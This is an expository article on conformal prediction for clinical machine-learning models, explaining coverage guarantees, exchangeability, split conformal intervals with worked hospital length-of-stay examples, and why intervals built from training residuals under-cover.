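# Distribution-free prediction intervals for clinical machine-learning models: what coverage is guaranteed, and where simpler methods fall short

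## What does a 90% prediction interval promise about a patient?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain one future observation with a stated probability. Clinical machine-learning models usually return a single number for each patient, such as a drug dose or a length of stay, and a prediction interval around that number shows how far off it may be. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building these intervals around any model's output. The methods set the width from the model's errors on patients whose data were not used to fit it, and they come with a mathematical guarantee about how often the intervals contain the true value.

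When a patient is admitted, a model predicts a hospital stay of five days, with a 90% interval of 1 to 13 days. A bed manager will probably take this to mean that about nine in ten patients go home within their predicted range. That is nearly right for a prediction interval, with important qualifications. But two other kinds of range are also labelled "90%", and they can be badly wrong for planning beds.

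### Ranges for averages and ranges for patients

A confidence interval is a range for a parameter, a fixed but unknown quantity such as the average hospital stay of all patients. Its probability refers to hypothetical repetitions of a study, as the European Food Safety Authority notes in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 90% of their 90% confidence intervals would contain the parameter.

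Such a range can be very narrow. Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, analysed 61,538 American hospital admissions from 2019. The mean stay was 4.9 days, with a standard deviation of 7.1 days and a median of 3. If the admissions are treated as independent, the standard error of the mean is 7.1/√61,538, or about 0.03 days. A 90% confidence interval for the mean therefore runs from roughly 4.85 to 4.95 days, a little over two hours. No stay counted in whole days falls inside it. The middle half of the patients stayed between two and six days, and collecting more records would not narrow that spread.

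The arithmetic behind this gap is old. In 1935 the statistician R. A. Fisher published a formula for predicting the next draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With n past observations, their mean m, their standard deviation s, and a multiplier t from a standard table, the two ranges are:

- confidence interval for the mean: m ± t · s · √(1/n)
- prediction interval for the next observation: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

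The extra 1 under the second root accounts for the new observation's own variation. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, illustrate Fisher's rule with 19 counts that students recorded in 1900 while drawing balls from an urn. The mean was 16.53 and the standard deviation 3.32, and t is 2.101 for a 95% range. The confidence interval for the mean is 14.9 to 18.1, and only 9 of the 19 counts lie in it. The prediction interval, 9.4 to 23.7, contains all 19 counts and the twentieth, which was 16. (The tutorial's interval is slightly narrower because it omits the square-root factor.) As n grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point, while the prediction interval levels off at about two standard deviations on either side of the mean.

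A 90% Bayesian credible interval is a range that holds 90% of the probability for a parameter after an analyst updates a prior distribution with the data. Someone who accepts the prior and the model can say that the parameter lies in the range with probability 90%, a statement that a confidence interval doesn't justify. But if the parameter is an average, the credible interval shrinks with more data, much as a confidence interval does. Bayesian analysts can also compute a prediction interval for the next patient by adding the patient-to-patient variation back in, though its coverage depends on the model being right.

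Intervals that leave the variation out can miss most patients, as seems to have happened in the study of American admissions. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model on top of a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Its 95% intervals had a mean width of 0.75 days and contained the true length of stay for 14.1% of patients. Conformal intervals around the forest's predictions had a mean width of 16.3 days and contained it for 95.0%. With a 90% target, coverage was 12.0% for the Bayesian intervals and 90.0% for the conformal ones. The researchers conclude that even well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainty falls far short of its target.

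The intervals seem simply to have been too narrow for individual patients. A 95% interval 0.75 days wide corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.19 days, the value the paper reports before recalibration (it was 2.71 days afterwards), but the model's typical error was about 6 days. Intervals that narrow behave like ranges for a mean, so nobody should expect them to contain individual patients' outcomes. The result illustrates the confusion well, but it is weak evidence against Bayesian prediction intervals in general.

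Even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes, as Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in three preregistered randomized experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and would pay more for it, compared with participants who saw prediction intervals. People also misinterpret what a confidence interval says about a mean. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a survey of 562 Dutch students and researchers who judged six false statements about such an interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made almost no difference. Loose terminology adds to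 the confusion. For example, *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) uses "confidence intervals" to mean ranges for individual patients.

### Coverage and what it averages over

Coverage is the share of new cases whose true outcome falls inside the interval. The target level is the coverage the user asks for, written 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of misses (0.1 for a 90% interval). Under-coverage means coverage below that level. For a model that predicts a diagnosis, a prediction set takes the place of the interval and lists diagnoses that should contain the true one.

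Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the usual goal as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X stands for what the model knows about the new patient, Y for the patient's outcome and C(X) for the interval or set. This is marginal coverage. The probability averages over two things: which new patient turns up, and which past patients happened to supply the data that set the interval's width. Both averages can hide trouble. Intervals can reach 90% overall while missing many of the patients with long stays. And an unlucky batch of past patients can leave a hospital with intervals that are too narrow for everyone who comes later. *PRESCCO* (2026), on intervals for studies where one of the predictors is only partly observed, keeps this second problem in view by separating the expected coverage rate, averaged over imagined repetitions of a study,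 from the coverage rate of the interval that one study produced. A hospital normally has one study.

The 90% also describes the procedure more than any single interval. Shafer and Vovk treat it as a probability that holds before anyone sees the data, when it would be safe to offer bets on it. After seeing the data, one may want to withdraw the offer. For example, when a model chooses between two labels, a valid 95% procedure will sometimes return both, which is certain to be right, and sometimes neither, which is certain to be wrong. It can do this and still be right 95% of the time. So for the patient with the interval of 1 to 13 days, a doctor who knows that no nursing-home place will come free this month can reasonably put the chance of discharge by day 13 well below 90%.

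A method can have 90% coverage and still be useless. For example, a program would have exactly 90% coverage if it picked nine patients in ten at random, gave them the range "zero days to infinity", and gave the rest an empty range. Any comparison of methods therefore has to include the width of the intervals.

Analysts set the interval's width using residuals. A residual is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction, so if the model predicts a five-day stay and the patient stays nine days, the residual is four days. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits quirks and noise in the data it was trained on, and its errors on those patients are then smaller than its errors on anyone else. Analysts therefore divide their records into a training set, which they use to fit the model; a calibration set, which they use only to set the width; and a test set, which they use only to check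 coverage.

*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) gives a clinical example of this division, using stays in 18 Swiss intensive care units. The most recent quarter of the data, 77,312 stays, formed the test set. A random two thirds of the older stays were used for fitting and the rest for calibration. For each unit, a plain linear regression predicted the logarithm of the length of stay from variables such as illness severity, nursing workload, age and sex. Every conformal method compared had the correct coverage on the test stays, averaged over patients, at all target levels.

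### Shuffling the records

The guarantee assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that reordering their records, including the new patient's unknown outcome, would not change the records' joint probability distribution. Shafer and Vovk illustrate this with tiles in a bag. Someone who sees the tiles 4, 3, 4, 7 and 7, without knowing their original order, should put the chance that the last one was a 4 at two in five.

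Suppose a model fitted on other patients makes predictions for 99 calibration patients and one new patient. If the 100 patients are exchangeable and no two errors tie, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest. Conformal prediction uses this fact about ranks to build its intervals.

A more familiar assumption in statistics is that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so that each patient is a separate draw from the same population. This assumption implies exchangeability but is stronger, because exchangeable patients can be dependent. In an example adapted from Shafer and Vovk, 90% of patients in one hospital stay longer than a week, compared with 10% in another. A coin toss picks the hospital, and two patients then come from it at random. Each patient has a 50% chance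 of a long stay, so if the stays were independent, both would be long with probability 0.25. The actual probability is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, because one long stay makes it more likely that the coin picked the hospital with longer stays. The patients are still exchangeable, because swapping them doesn't change the joint probabilities.

Exchangeability fails when the model's errors vary with a patient's date or origin. For example, stays may get shorter over the years, or the calibration patients may come from one hospital and the new patient from another. A random split of old records avoids the problem because chance alone decides which records go into the calibration set and which into the test set. The 95.0% coverage in the American study came from repeated random splits of a single year's admissions, so coverage close to 95% was expected. In the Swiss study, the test stays were later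 than the calibration stays, so the design did not guarantee correct coverage. The Swiss result is therefore somewhat more reassuring for a hospital that wants to use such intervals next year.

### What "distribution-free" leaves to the user

Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because its marginal coverage holds for any distribution of the data, as long as the data are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that this guarantee needs no conditions on the fitted model and holds at any sample size, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only approximately and for large samples.

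In the American data, a 90% range for one patient's stay, calculated as if stays followed a normal distribution, would be 4.9 ± 1.645 × 7.1, or −6.8 to 16.6 days. The lower end is impossible. Most real stays last a few days and some last much longer, a skewed pattern that a normal distribution cannot match. Textbook intervals for linear regression also assume that the errors spread equally widely for every patient and that the regression equation has the right form. A conformal interval needs none of these three assumptions to reach its target coverage on average. If the model is bad, the intervals widen to fit its errors and may even become infinite.

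Users still have to justify the assumption of exchangeability, and no calculation on the calibration set alone can establish it for next year's patients. The hospital also has to set aside patients with known outcomes and record those outcomes properly, because the guarantee applies to the outcomes as recorded. The guarantee does not require outcomes to be equally variable across patients, but if every patient gets an interval of the same width, it will tend to be too wide for the predictable patients and too narrow for the unpredictable ones.

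### Origins

Samuel Wilks was working on a related idea, tolerance regions, in 1941, but conformal prediction came out of machine learning. In 1998 Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, in *Learning by Transduction*, attached a measure of confidence to each classification by a support vector machine, a method that separates two classes using a small number of critical examples. They tested it on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s. According to the history in Angelopoulos and colleagues, Papadopoulos and co-workers introduced the version with a separate calibration set in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. A 2018 paper by Lei and colleagues strongly influenced the statisticians who took up the subject, and *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) extended the approach to survival times. Clinical researchers were slow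 to adopt it. When Vazquez and Facelli searched the literature in April 2021, they found only 14 clinical papers, on problems such as progression to dementia, severe abdominal pain and stroke risk, and most of the research teams had worked without input from practising clinicians.

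## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into an interval?

In split conformal prediction, the version that practitioners use most, each past patient serves either to fit the model or to measure its errors, never both. The recipe, as Angelopoulos and colleagues give it, has five steps:

1. Divide the past patients at random into a training set and a calibration set. Call the number of calibration patients n.
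2. Fit the model on the training set, and then leave it alone.
3. For each calibration patient, calculate the absolute residual, meaning the residual without its sign.
4. Put the n absolute residuals in order of size, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
5. For a new patient, report the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

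Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients, and the model's errors in predicting their lengths of stay, in days, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 4.5 and 9.0. For a 90% interval, k is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 4.5 days. A new patient with a predicted stay of 5 days gets an interval of 0.5 to 9.5 days, and one with a predicted stay of 12 days gets 7.5 to 16.5 days. Every interval is nine days wide, though other versions of the method vary the width by patient.

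With an 80% target, k is 16 and q is 3.1 days, so the patient with the five-day prediction gets an interval of 1.9 to 8.1 days. With a 95% target, k is 19 and q rises to 9.0 days, entirely because of one patient with a nine-day error. The interval is then −4 to 14 days, and the hospital can cut it off at zero without losing coverage, because no stay is negative.

Cutting at zero matters in practice. The conformal intervals that Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues built for American admissions were 16.3 days wide, so q was about 8.2 days. The median stay was 3 days. Any patient with a predicted stay shorter than q had a lower limit below zero, so the interval gave only an upper limit.

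### How few patients are too few?

The method uses the k-th smallest error, so k can't be larger than n. This requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 9 calibration patients for a 90% interval, 19 for a 95% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. With fewer, q is infinite by convention, as *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) explains. The hospital with 19 patients can have a finite 95% interval, but its 99% interval would include every possible value.

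With only eight past errors, conformal prediction returns an infinite interval when the target is 90% coverage. A ninth patient has a one in nine chance of having the largest error, so an interval based on the largest of the eight would have only 88.9% coverage. A finite interval requires errors from at least nine patients, and with exactly nine, its width depends entirely on the single worst prediction.

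Lengths of stay have a long upper tail, so an interval that extends equally far above and below the prediction fits them poorly. An exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book sets the two limits separately. The analyst ranks the signed residuals, once to find how far stays run over the prediction and once to find how far they fall short, using α/2 in place of α each time. At most 5% of patients then fall beyond each end of a 90% interval, whereas all the misses could be at the upper end of the symmetric interval. However, both limits are finite only if there are at least 19 calibration patients.

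### The proof

Let the fitted model be f, and let R₁, …, Rₙ be the absolute residuals of the calibration patients, so that Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|. The new patient's absolute residual, Rₙ₊₁, is not yet known. The interval contains the new patient's outcome exactly when Rₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

Now imagine ranking all n + 1 errors together, and suppose for the moment that no two are equal. If the errors are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. What remains is to connect the rank with q:

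- If the new error is larger than q, then at least k calibration errors are smaller than it, so its rank is at least k + 1.
- If the new error is smaller than q, then at most k − 1 calibration errors are smaller than it, so its rank is at most k.

The interval therefore succeeds for k of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, and

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example there are 20 possible ranks and 18 of them are successes, which gives exactly 90%. That is the entire proof.

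The same formula limits how far coverage can exceed the target. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) proved this upper bound in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. With 50 calibration patients and a 90% target, coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%. If a hospital finds its conformal intervals too wide to be useful, the reason is not that coverage is far above the target.

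Ties between errors complicate the upper bound on coverage but not the lower one. Suppose a model predicts stays in whole days and is wrong by exactly one day for 97% of patients and by more for the rest. Then q will usually be one day, and the interval will contain the true stay for about 97% of patients whether the target was 90% or 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for this by adding to the upper bound the probability that the new error equals one of the calibration errors. With whole-day errors that probability can be close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Lei and colleagues point out that breaking ties at random removes the problem. Some papers ignore ties. For example, the proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives coverage as exactly k/(n + 1), which is only right when there are no ties. This matters little for clinical users, since ties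 can only increase coverage.

### Why n + 1?

Conformal prediction sets q to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration error, where the added 1 counts the new patient. A simpler rule leaves out the new patient and uses the ⌈(1 − α)n⌉-th smallest, which is the error that at least 90% of the calibration patients stay within when α = 0.1. With 19 calibration patients, both rules pick the 18th smallest error. With 20, the conformal rule picks the 19th, which gives coverage of 19/21 (90.5%), while the simpler rule still picks the 18th, which gives 18/21 (85.7%).

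The rank argument gives these figures for a 90% target when there are no ties:

| Calibration patients | Coverage without the "+1" | Coverage with the "+1" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the correction in a way that may be more intuitive. Coverage on the calibration patients is a noisy estimate of coverage on future patients, so an analyst who tunes q until the estimate just reaches 90% will tend to get less than 90% on future patients. The correction therefore raises the target on the calibration set slightly, to (1 − α)(1 + 1/n). With 20 patients the target is 94.5%, so the interval has to contain 19 of the 20 outcomes.

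The "+1" correction hardly matters in large datasets. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues set aside 16% of their admissions for calibration, about 9,800 patients, so the correction moves q up by only one place in the ordered list. In a small clinic's data, it can determine whether a 90% interval actually has 90% coverage.

### What must be exchangeable, and what must be fixed

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new error is equally likely to take any rank. This step requires the errors to be exchangeable, but a hospital can argue only that its patients are. To infer that the errors are exchangeable too, the proof requires the model to be fixed before anyone uses the calibration patients.

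If f is fixed, the same function is used to calculate the error for each of the n + 1 patients. Swapping the new patient with a calibration patient just swaps their errors, so exchangeable patients have exchangeable errors. The proof in Barber's tutorial slides, *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, begins with the fact that the calibration patients and the new patient are still exchangeable after conditioning on the fitted model. If the calibration patients had helped to fit f, it would depend on them and not on the new patient. A swap would then change f itself, and the argument would fail.

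According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the proof holds if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable given the training data. The training patients can therefore come from a different population. A hospital could buy a model that a company fitted to another country's records ten years ago, calibrate it on its own recent patients, and have valid intervals for further patients of the same kind. If the model predicts poorly for the hospital's patients, the intervals will be wide.

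But "fixed" has to cover every choice about the model, including those that don't feel like fitting. In another exercise in the book, an analyst has two finished models and keeps the one with the smaller average squared error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration patients' data influenced the choice and the new patient's data didn't.

With nine calibration patients, a 90% target, and two equally good models whose errors are unrelated, either model alone would have 90% coverage. If an analyst calibrates both and keeps the one with the narrower interval, coverage falls to 85.3%. Real models tend to make large errors on the same patients, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the safe practice is to choose between models using patients outside the calibration set.

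### Counting patients, not measurements

Analysts can also go wrong by counting repeated measurements from one patient as separate patients, such as treating thirty daily blood tests as thirty calibration patients. Barber's slides give a dependent time series as an example of data that are not exchangeable, and much clinical data comes in that form.

Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) faced this problem in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*. They wanted intervals around a neural network's predictions of radiation dose for people with head-and-neck cancer. The network predicts a dose for each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, and each dose map has about two million voxels. Pooling the errors from all voxels of all calibration patients would give an enormous list to rank, but the guarantee would not apply because the voxels are not exchangeable.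 One can reasonably assume only that the patients are exchangeable.

The researchers therefore reduced each patient to a single number, a nonconformity score. This is any measure of how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. The absolute residual is the simplest example, and the rank argument works in the same way for any other score that the analyst fixes in advance. (Scores based on a classifier's probabilities lead to sets of diagnoses instead of intervals.)

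The study had 100 patients whose data was not used to build the network. It divided them at random 25 times, each time using 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. With a 90% coverage target, q was the 46th smallest of the 50 calibration scores. When the score was a patient's largest error at any voxel, the intervals had to contain the true dose at every voxel in the patient's body. They did so for 91% of test patients on average.

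The median width of these intervals was between 44 and 56 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), depending on the part of the body. The network's average error was 2.5 gray and the whole scale ran from 0 to 80, so intervals this wide would be of little help in planning treatment. The researchers then switched to a score that only required the intervals to be right for at least 90% of a patient's voxels. On average, the intervals met this standard for 90% of patients, and their median width fell to about 18 gray. Both scores achieved their target coverage, but they defined coverage differently, and clinicians would need to decide whether they can accept intervals that are wrong for up to a tenth of a patient's voxels.

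Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues raise a related worry about their American data. They say that the correlation between patients' stays in the same hospital violates exchangeability, so calibrating on the pooled patients gives no finite-sample guarantee. This seems too pessimistic for their own test, because a random split keeps even correlated patients exchangeable. The worry is justified for a patient from a hospital with no patients in the calibration set.

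### A bad model pays in width

If every error in the worked example were doubled, coverage would still be 90% because the order of the errors would stay the same, but the intervals would be wider. The 18th smallest error would be 9.0 days instead of 4.5, so the patient with a predicted stay of 5 days would get an interval of 0 to 14 days instead of 0.5 to 9.5.

A conformal interval can be valid even when the model is useless. If a model predicts a stay of zero days for everyone, each patient's error is the length of their stay, and the conformal interval runs from zero to roughly the 90th percentile of past stays. This is a valid 90% interval, but the hospital could have read it off a histogram of those stays without using a model.

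Lei and colleagues used simulations to check that coverage holds up when the model is wrong. They fitted a linear regression with ten predictors to 100 simulated records, asked for 90% intervals, and compared split conformal prediction with the textbook interval for linear regression. The figures are averages over 50 repetitions:

| Simulated data | Split conformal: coverage and width | Textbook interval: coverage and width |
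|---|---|---|
| Linear relationship, normal errors | 90.5%, 3.8 | 90.0%, 3.5 |
| Curved relationship, many extreme errors | 89.8%, 7.4 | 93.3%, 8.7 |
| Linear relationship, extreme errors of uneven spread, correlated predictors | 89.6%, 24.9 | 94.3%, 33.9 |

The conformal interval is slightly wider than the textbook interval when the textbook assumptions hold. When they fail, the conformal interval's coverage stays within simulation error of the 90% target, while the textbook interval's coverage does not; here it is above 90% because the interval is too wide.

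Interval widths are a fairer measure of model quality when the models are compared on the same kind of data, and the data in the table become noisier from row to row. With 500 records and 490 predictors, ordinary linear regression performs very badly, whereas ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, performs well. Conformal intervals around both models had 90.3% coverage, but the average width was 8.1 for ordinary regression and 3.3 for ridge regression. These figures come from a version of conformal prediction that refits the model instead of splitting the data. Half the records would have been too few to fit 490 coefficients by ordinary regression. Lei and colleagues also tried five other kinds of model, including random forests, and found coverage of almost exactly 90% throughout, with widths that closely followed the models' errors on new data.

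So correct coverage is no evidence that a model is good. The width is what shows how much the model knows.

Splitting the data has a drawback, because patients in the calibration set can't help to fit the model, and a model fitted to fewer patients usually makes larger errors. Barber and colleagues note that a small training set leads to wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes their width erratic. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Lei and colleagues used equal halves for simplicity, but suggest that a complex model may warrant more than half of the data for training. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues had four training patients for every calibration patient. Other methods avoid the split, but they need more computing or give a weaker guarantee.

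### Whose 90%?

The guarantee averages over both calibration patients and new patients, with the model held fixed. Before the hospital collects its 19 errors, the next patient's error has a 5% chance of landing in each of the 20 gaps around them. This is no longer true once the errors are known, because there is no reason to expect an error between 0.2 and 0.3 days to be exactly as likely as one between 4.5 and 9.0 days. The actual coverage of the interval ± 4.5 days is the share of all future patients whose errors are at most 4.5 days, and it may be somewhat above or below 90%.

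*Conformal inference for regression models*, a demonstration from the developers of the tidymodels statistical software, gives an example with simulated data. With 250 calibration points and a 90% target, the rank argument gives an average coverage of 226/251, or 90.0%. The intervals contained 93.0% of 10,000 test points, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the test set. They extended about 0.37 on either side of the prediction, when about 0.33 would have been enough for 90% coverage given the simulated noise. The errors in the one calibration set used for all the test points therefore seem to have been a little larger than usual.

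A less fortunate draw of calibration patients would have raised the chance of a miss for every new patient. In the hospital with 19 calibration patients, each new patient has a 10% chance of falling outside the interval. If the misses were independent, two new patients would both fall outside 1% of the time. Because both intervals use the same q, the probability is 6/420, or about 1.4%.

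## Why do errors on the training patients give no guarantee?

Setting patients aside for calibration leaves fewer for training. An analyst could avoid this by fitting the model to all the patients and setting the interval's width from its errors on those same patients. Barber and colleagues call the result the naive interval. It runs from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q, where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest absolute training residual and n is now the number of training patients. Split conformal prediction uses the same formula, including the "+1", but with residuals from the calibration patients.

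The rank argument no longer works, because swapping the new patient with a training patient would change the model. The training residuals are still exchangeable with each other, but not with the new patient's error. The analyst chose the model to make the training residuals small, without knowing the new patient's outcome, so the new patient's error tends to rank higher than it would by chance.

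Suppose, for example, that a model predicts the average stay of two past patients, and the target level is two in three. Then k is 2, and q is the larger of the two residuals. If the patients stayed 3 and 7 days, the prediction is 5 days, both residuals are 2 days, and the naive interval is 3 to 7 days. The interval always runs from the shorter past stay to the longer one, so it contains the new patient's stay only if that stay is the middle one of the three. If the patients are exchangeable and there are no ties, this has a probability of one in three, whatever the distribution of stays. The coverage is therefore 33%, half the 67% target.

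### The gap in a linear regression

Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared training residuals as small as possible. Suppose each patient's outcome is a linear function of d normally distributed predictors, plus normal noise with variance σ². Two standard results then apply:

- average variance of a training residual: σ²(1 − d/n)
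- variance of a new patient's error: σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

With the true coefficients, the training residuals and the errors on new patients would both have variance σ². But the fitted coefficients partly follow the noise in the training outcomes. This removes, on average, a share d/n of the noise variance from the training residuals, making them too small. It also makes the coefficients slightly wrong, so the errors on new patients are too large.

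With 100 patients and 50 predictors, the training residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − 50/100) = 0.71 in units of σ, while a new patient's error has a standard deviation of √(1 + 50/49) = 1.42. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so for a 90% target q is about 1.645 × 0.71 = 1.16. For a new patient, the interval therefore reaches only 1.16/1.42 = 0.82 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, which gives about 59% coverage.

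| Predictors (n = 100) | Spread of training residuals | Spread of new patients' errors | Naive q | q needed for 90% | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.16 | 2.34 | 59% |
| 90 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 0.52 | 5.46 | 12% |

These figures are approximations based on the assumptions that q always takes its typical value and that new patients' errors are normal with a single standard deviation. The size of those errors actually depends on which patients the analyst trained on. With 90 predictors it varies a great deal between training sets, so the 12% is only a rough guide.

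The ratio of the naive width to the width needed is close to 1 − d/n, so coverage depends on the number of predictors per patient. With 1,000 patients, the same calculation gives 89.7% coverage for 10 predictors but 59% again for 500.

Barber and colleagues simulated this kind of regression with 100 training records and between 5 and 200 predictors. Coverage of the naive interval fell as the number of predictors grew, and it was zero with 100 or more. When there are at least as many predictors as records, least squares can fit every training outcome exactly. The training residuals are then all zero, so the interval has zero width.

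The textbook prediction interval for linear regression corrects the training residuals by dividing their sum of squares by n − d instead of n, where n is the number of training patients and d is the number of coefficients. It also adds a term for the uncertainty in the coefficients, which accounts for the larger errors on new patients. This works because d determines how much noise the fit absorbs. Random forests and neural networks, for which analysts most need such a correction, have no comparably exact formula.

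### Zero coverage at any sample size

A large dataset does not rescue the naive interval in general. For any sample of two or more patients, Barber and colleagues construct a distribution and a fitting algorithm for which the naive interval never contains the new patient's outcome. (The only condition is that α is at least 1/(n + 1), so that the interval is finite.)

In one construction, every patient's outcome is zero, and each patient has one predictor drawn from a normal distribution, so no two patients share the same value. The algorithm memorises the n training patients. It correctly predicts zero for their predictor values and predicts a number no smaller than n for any other value. All the training residuals are therefore zero, and the naive interval, which takes its width from those residuals, shrinks to a single point. With 100 training patients, that point is 100 or more for a new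 patient, whose true outcome is 0. Widening the interval by a fixed margin doesn't help, because the algorithm can be chosen so that its wrong predictions exceed that margin.

No hospital would use such an algorithm, but it shows why more data can't help. A perfect model, which predicts zero for everybody, has the same training residuals as the memorising one, and a larger sample only adds more zeros to both. Any rule that calculates a finite width from the training residuals alone must give both models the same width. For some memorising algorithm that width will be too small, so no such rule can guarantee coverage for every algorithm. In a calibration set, the two models' residuals would already differ on the first patient.

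Barber and colleagues expect the naive interval to under-cover in practice, not just in contrived cases. Nearest-neighbour prediction is a respectable method that has a milder form of the same problem. It predicts a patient's outcome as the average outcome of the K most similar training patients. Each training patient is among their own nearest neighbours, so their own outcome is part of the prediction. With K = 1, their own outcome is the whole prediction, so every training residual is zero.

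Suppose that K = 5, neighbouring patients have the same expected outcome, and the noise is normal. Training residuals then have variance σ²(1 − 1/5), while errors on new patients have variance σ²(1 + 1/5). By the same arithmetic as for least squares, intervals with a 90% target cover about 82% of new patients. The calculation does not depend on the number of patients, so coverage would be the same with a registry of a million patients as with one of ten thousand.

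### When the naive interval is nearly right

The case against the naive interval depends on the model changing when one patient is removed. If it barely changes, the training residuals are almost as good as errors on patients the model has never seen. Barber and colleagues make this precise with two conditions. Both compare the model fitted to all n patients with the model fitted after removing one of them:

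- In-sample stability: with probability at least 1 − ν, the prediction for the removed patient changes by at most ε.
- Out-of-sample stability: with probability at least 1 − ν, the prediction for a new patient changes by at most ε.

If both conditions hold, extending the naive interval by 2ε at each end gives coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. The error on a patient removed from the training set is a reasonable estimate of the error on a new patient. In-sample stability keeps that error close to the training residual, and the extra width covers the remaining difference.

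The guarantee is weak unless ν is tiny. With a 90% target and ν = 1%, the guaranteed coverage is only 50%. For a guarantee of 86%, removing a patient must shift the prediction by more than ε in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. An analyst can always make ν smaller by choosing a larger ε, but this widens the interval.

In-sample stability is usually harder to achieve than out-of-sample stability. In nearest-neighbour prediction, removing one of the n training patients affects a new patient's prediction only if the removed patient was one of the K neighbours, which has probability K/n. Out-of-sample stability is therefore excellent in a large registry. In-sample stability can still fail, because removing a patient also removes their outcome from their own prediction. Barber and colleagues also cite results showing that ridge regression satisfies both conditions, whereas methods that set many coefficients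 to exactly zero, such as the lasso, are incompatible with in-sample stability.

Overfitting has little effect on training residuals when a small regression is fitted to many patients. In least squares, refitting without a patient multiplies that patient's residual by 1/(1 − h), where h measures the patient's influence on the fit and averages d/n for d predictors and n patients. If a hospital predicts length of stay from 10 predictors using data on 10,000 patients, the average h is 0.001, so a typical residual grows by about 0.1%. The normal approximation then puts the coverage of the naive interval within a tenth of a percentage point of 90%.

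It is harder to know whether a flexible model is stable enough. An analyst can check this directly by removing patients and refitting, but doing this for every patient gives a full set of leave-one-out errors, so the training residuals are no longer needed. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes intervals that use calculated bounds on how much the fit can change. Calculating those bounds requires some knowledge of the algorithm.

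### Choosing a model with the calibration patients

Coverage also falls when a team uses its calibration patients to choose a model, as in the earlier example with two candidates. The team might try several sets of predictors, or several strengths of the ridge penalty, and keep the model with the narrowest intervals.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured the loss with many more candidates. In their simulations, each record had 300 predictors. The candidates were ridge regressions fitted to 300 separate training records, each using a random tenth of the predictors. The researchers calibrated every candidate on the same 100 records, kept the one with the narrowest interval, and made no correction for the choice. The target was 90%, and they repeated each simulation 5,000 times. In the version where every predictor mattered equally,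 the results were:

| Candidate models | Coverage | Width, compared with the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3% | 0.97 |
| 50 | 85.0% | 0.88 |
| 200 | 82.9% | 0.86 |
| 1,600 | 81.5% | 0.82 |

The last column compares the selected intervals with those of the single candidate that has the smallest average width when calibrated properly. With 1,600 candidates, the selected intervals are 18% narrower, but no candidate is accurate enough to justify intervals that narrow. The selected one happened to have small errors on those 100 records, so a team that reported its interval width would make the model look more accurate than it is.

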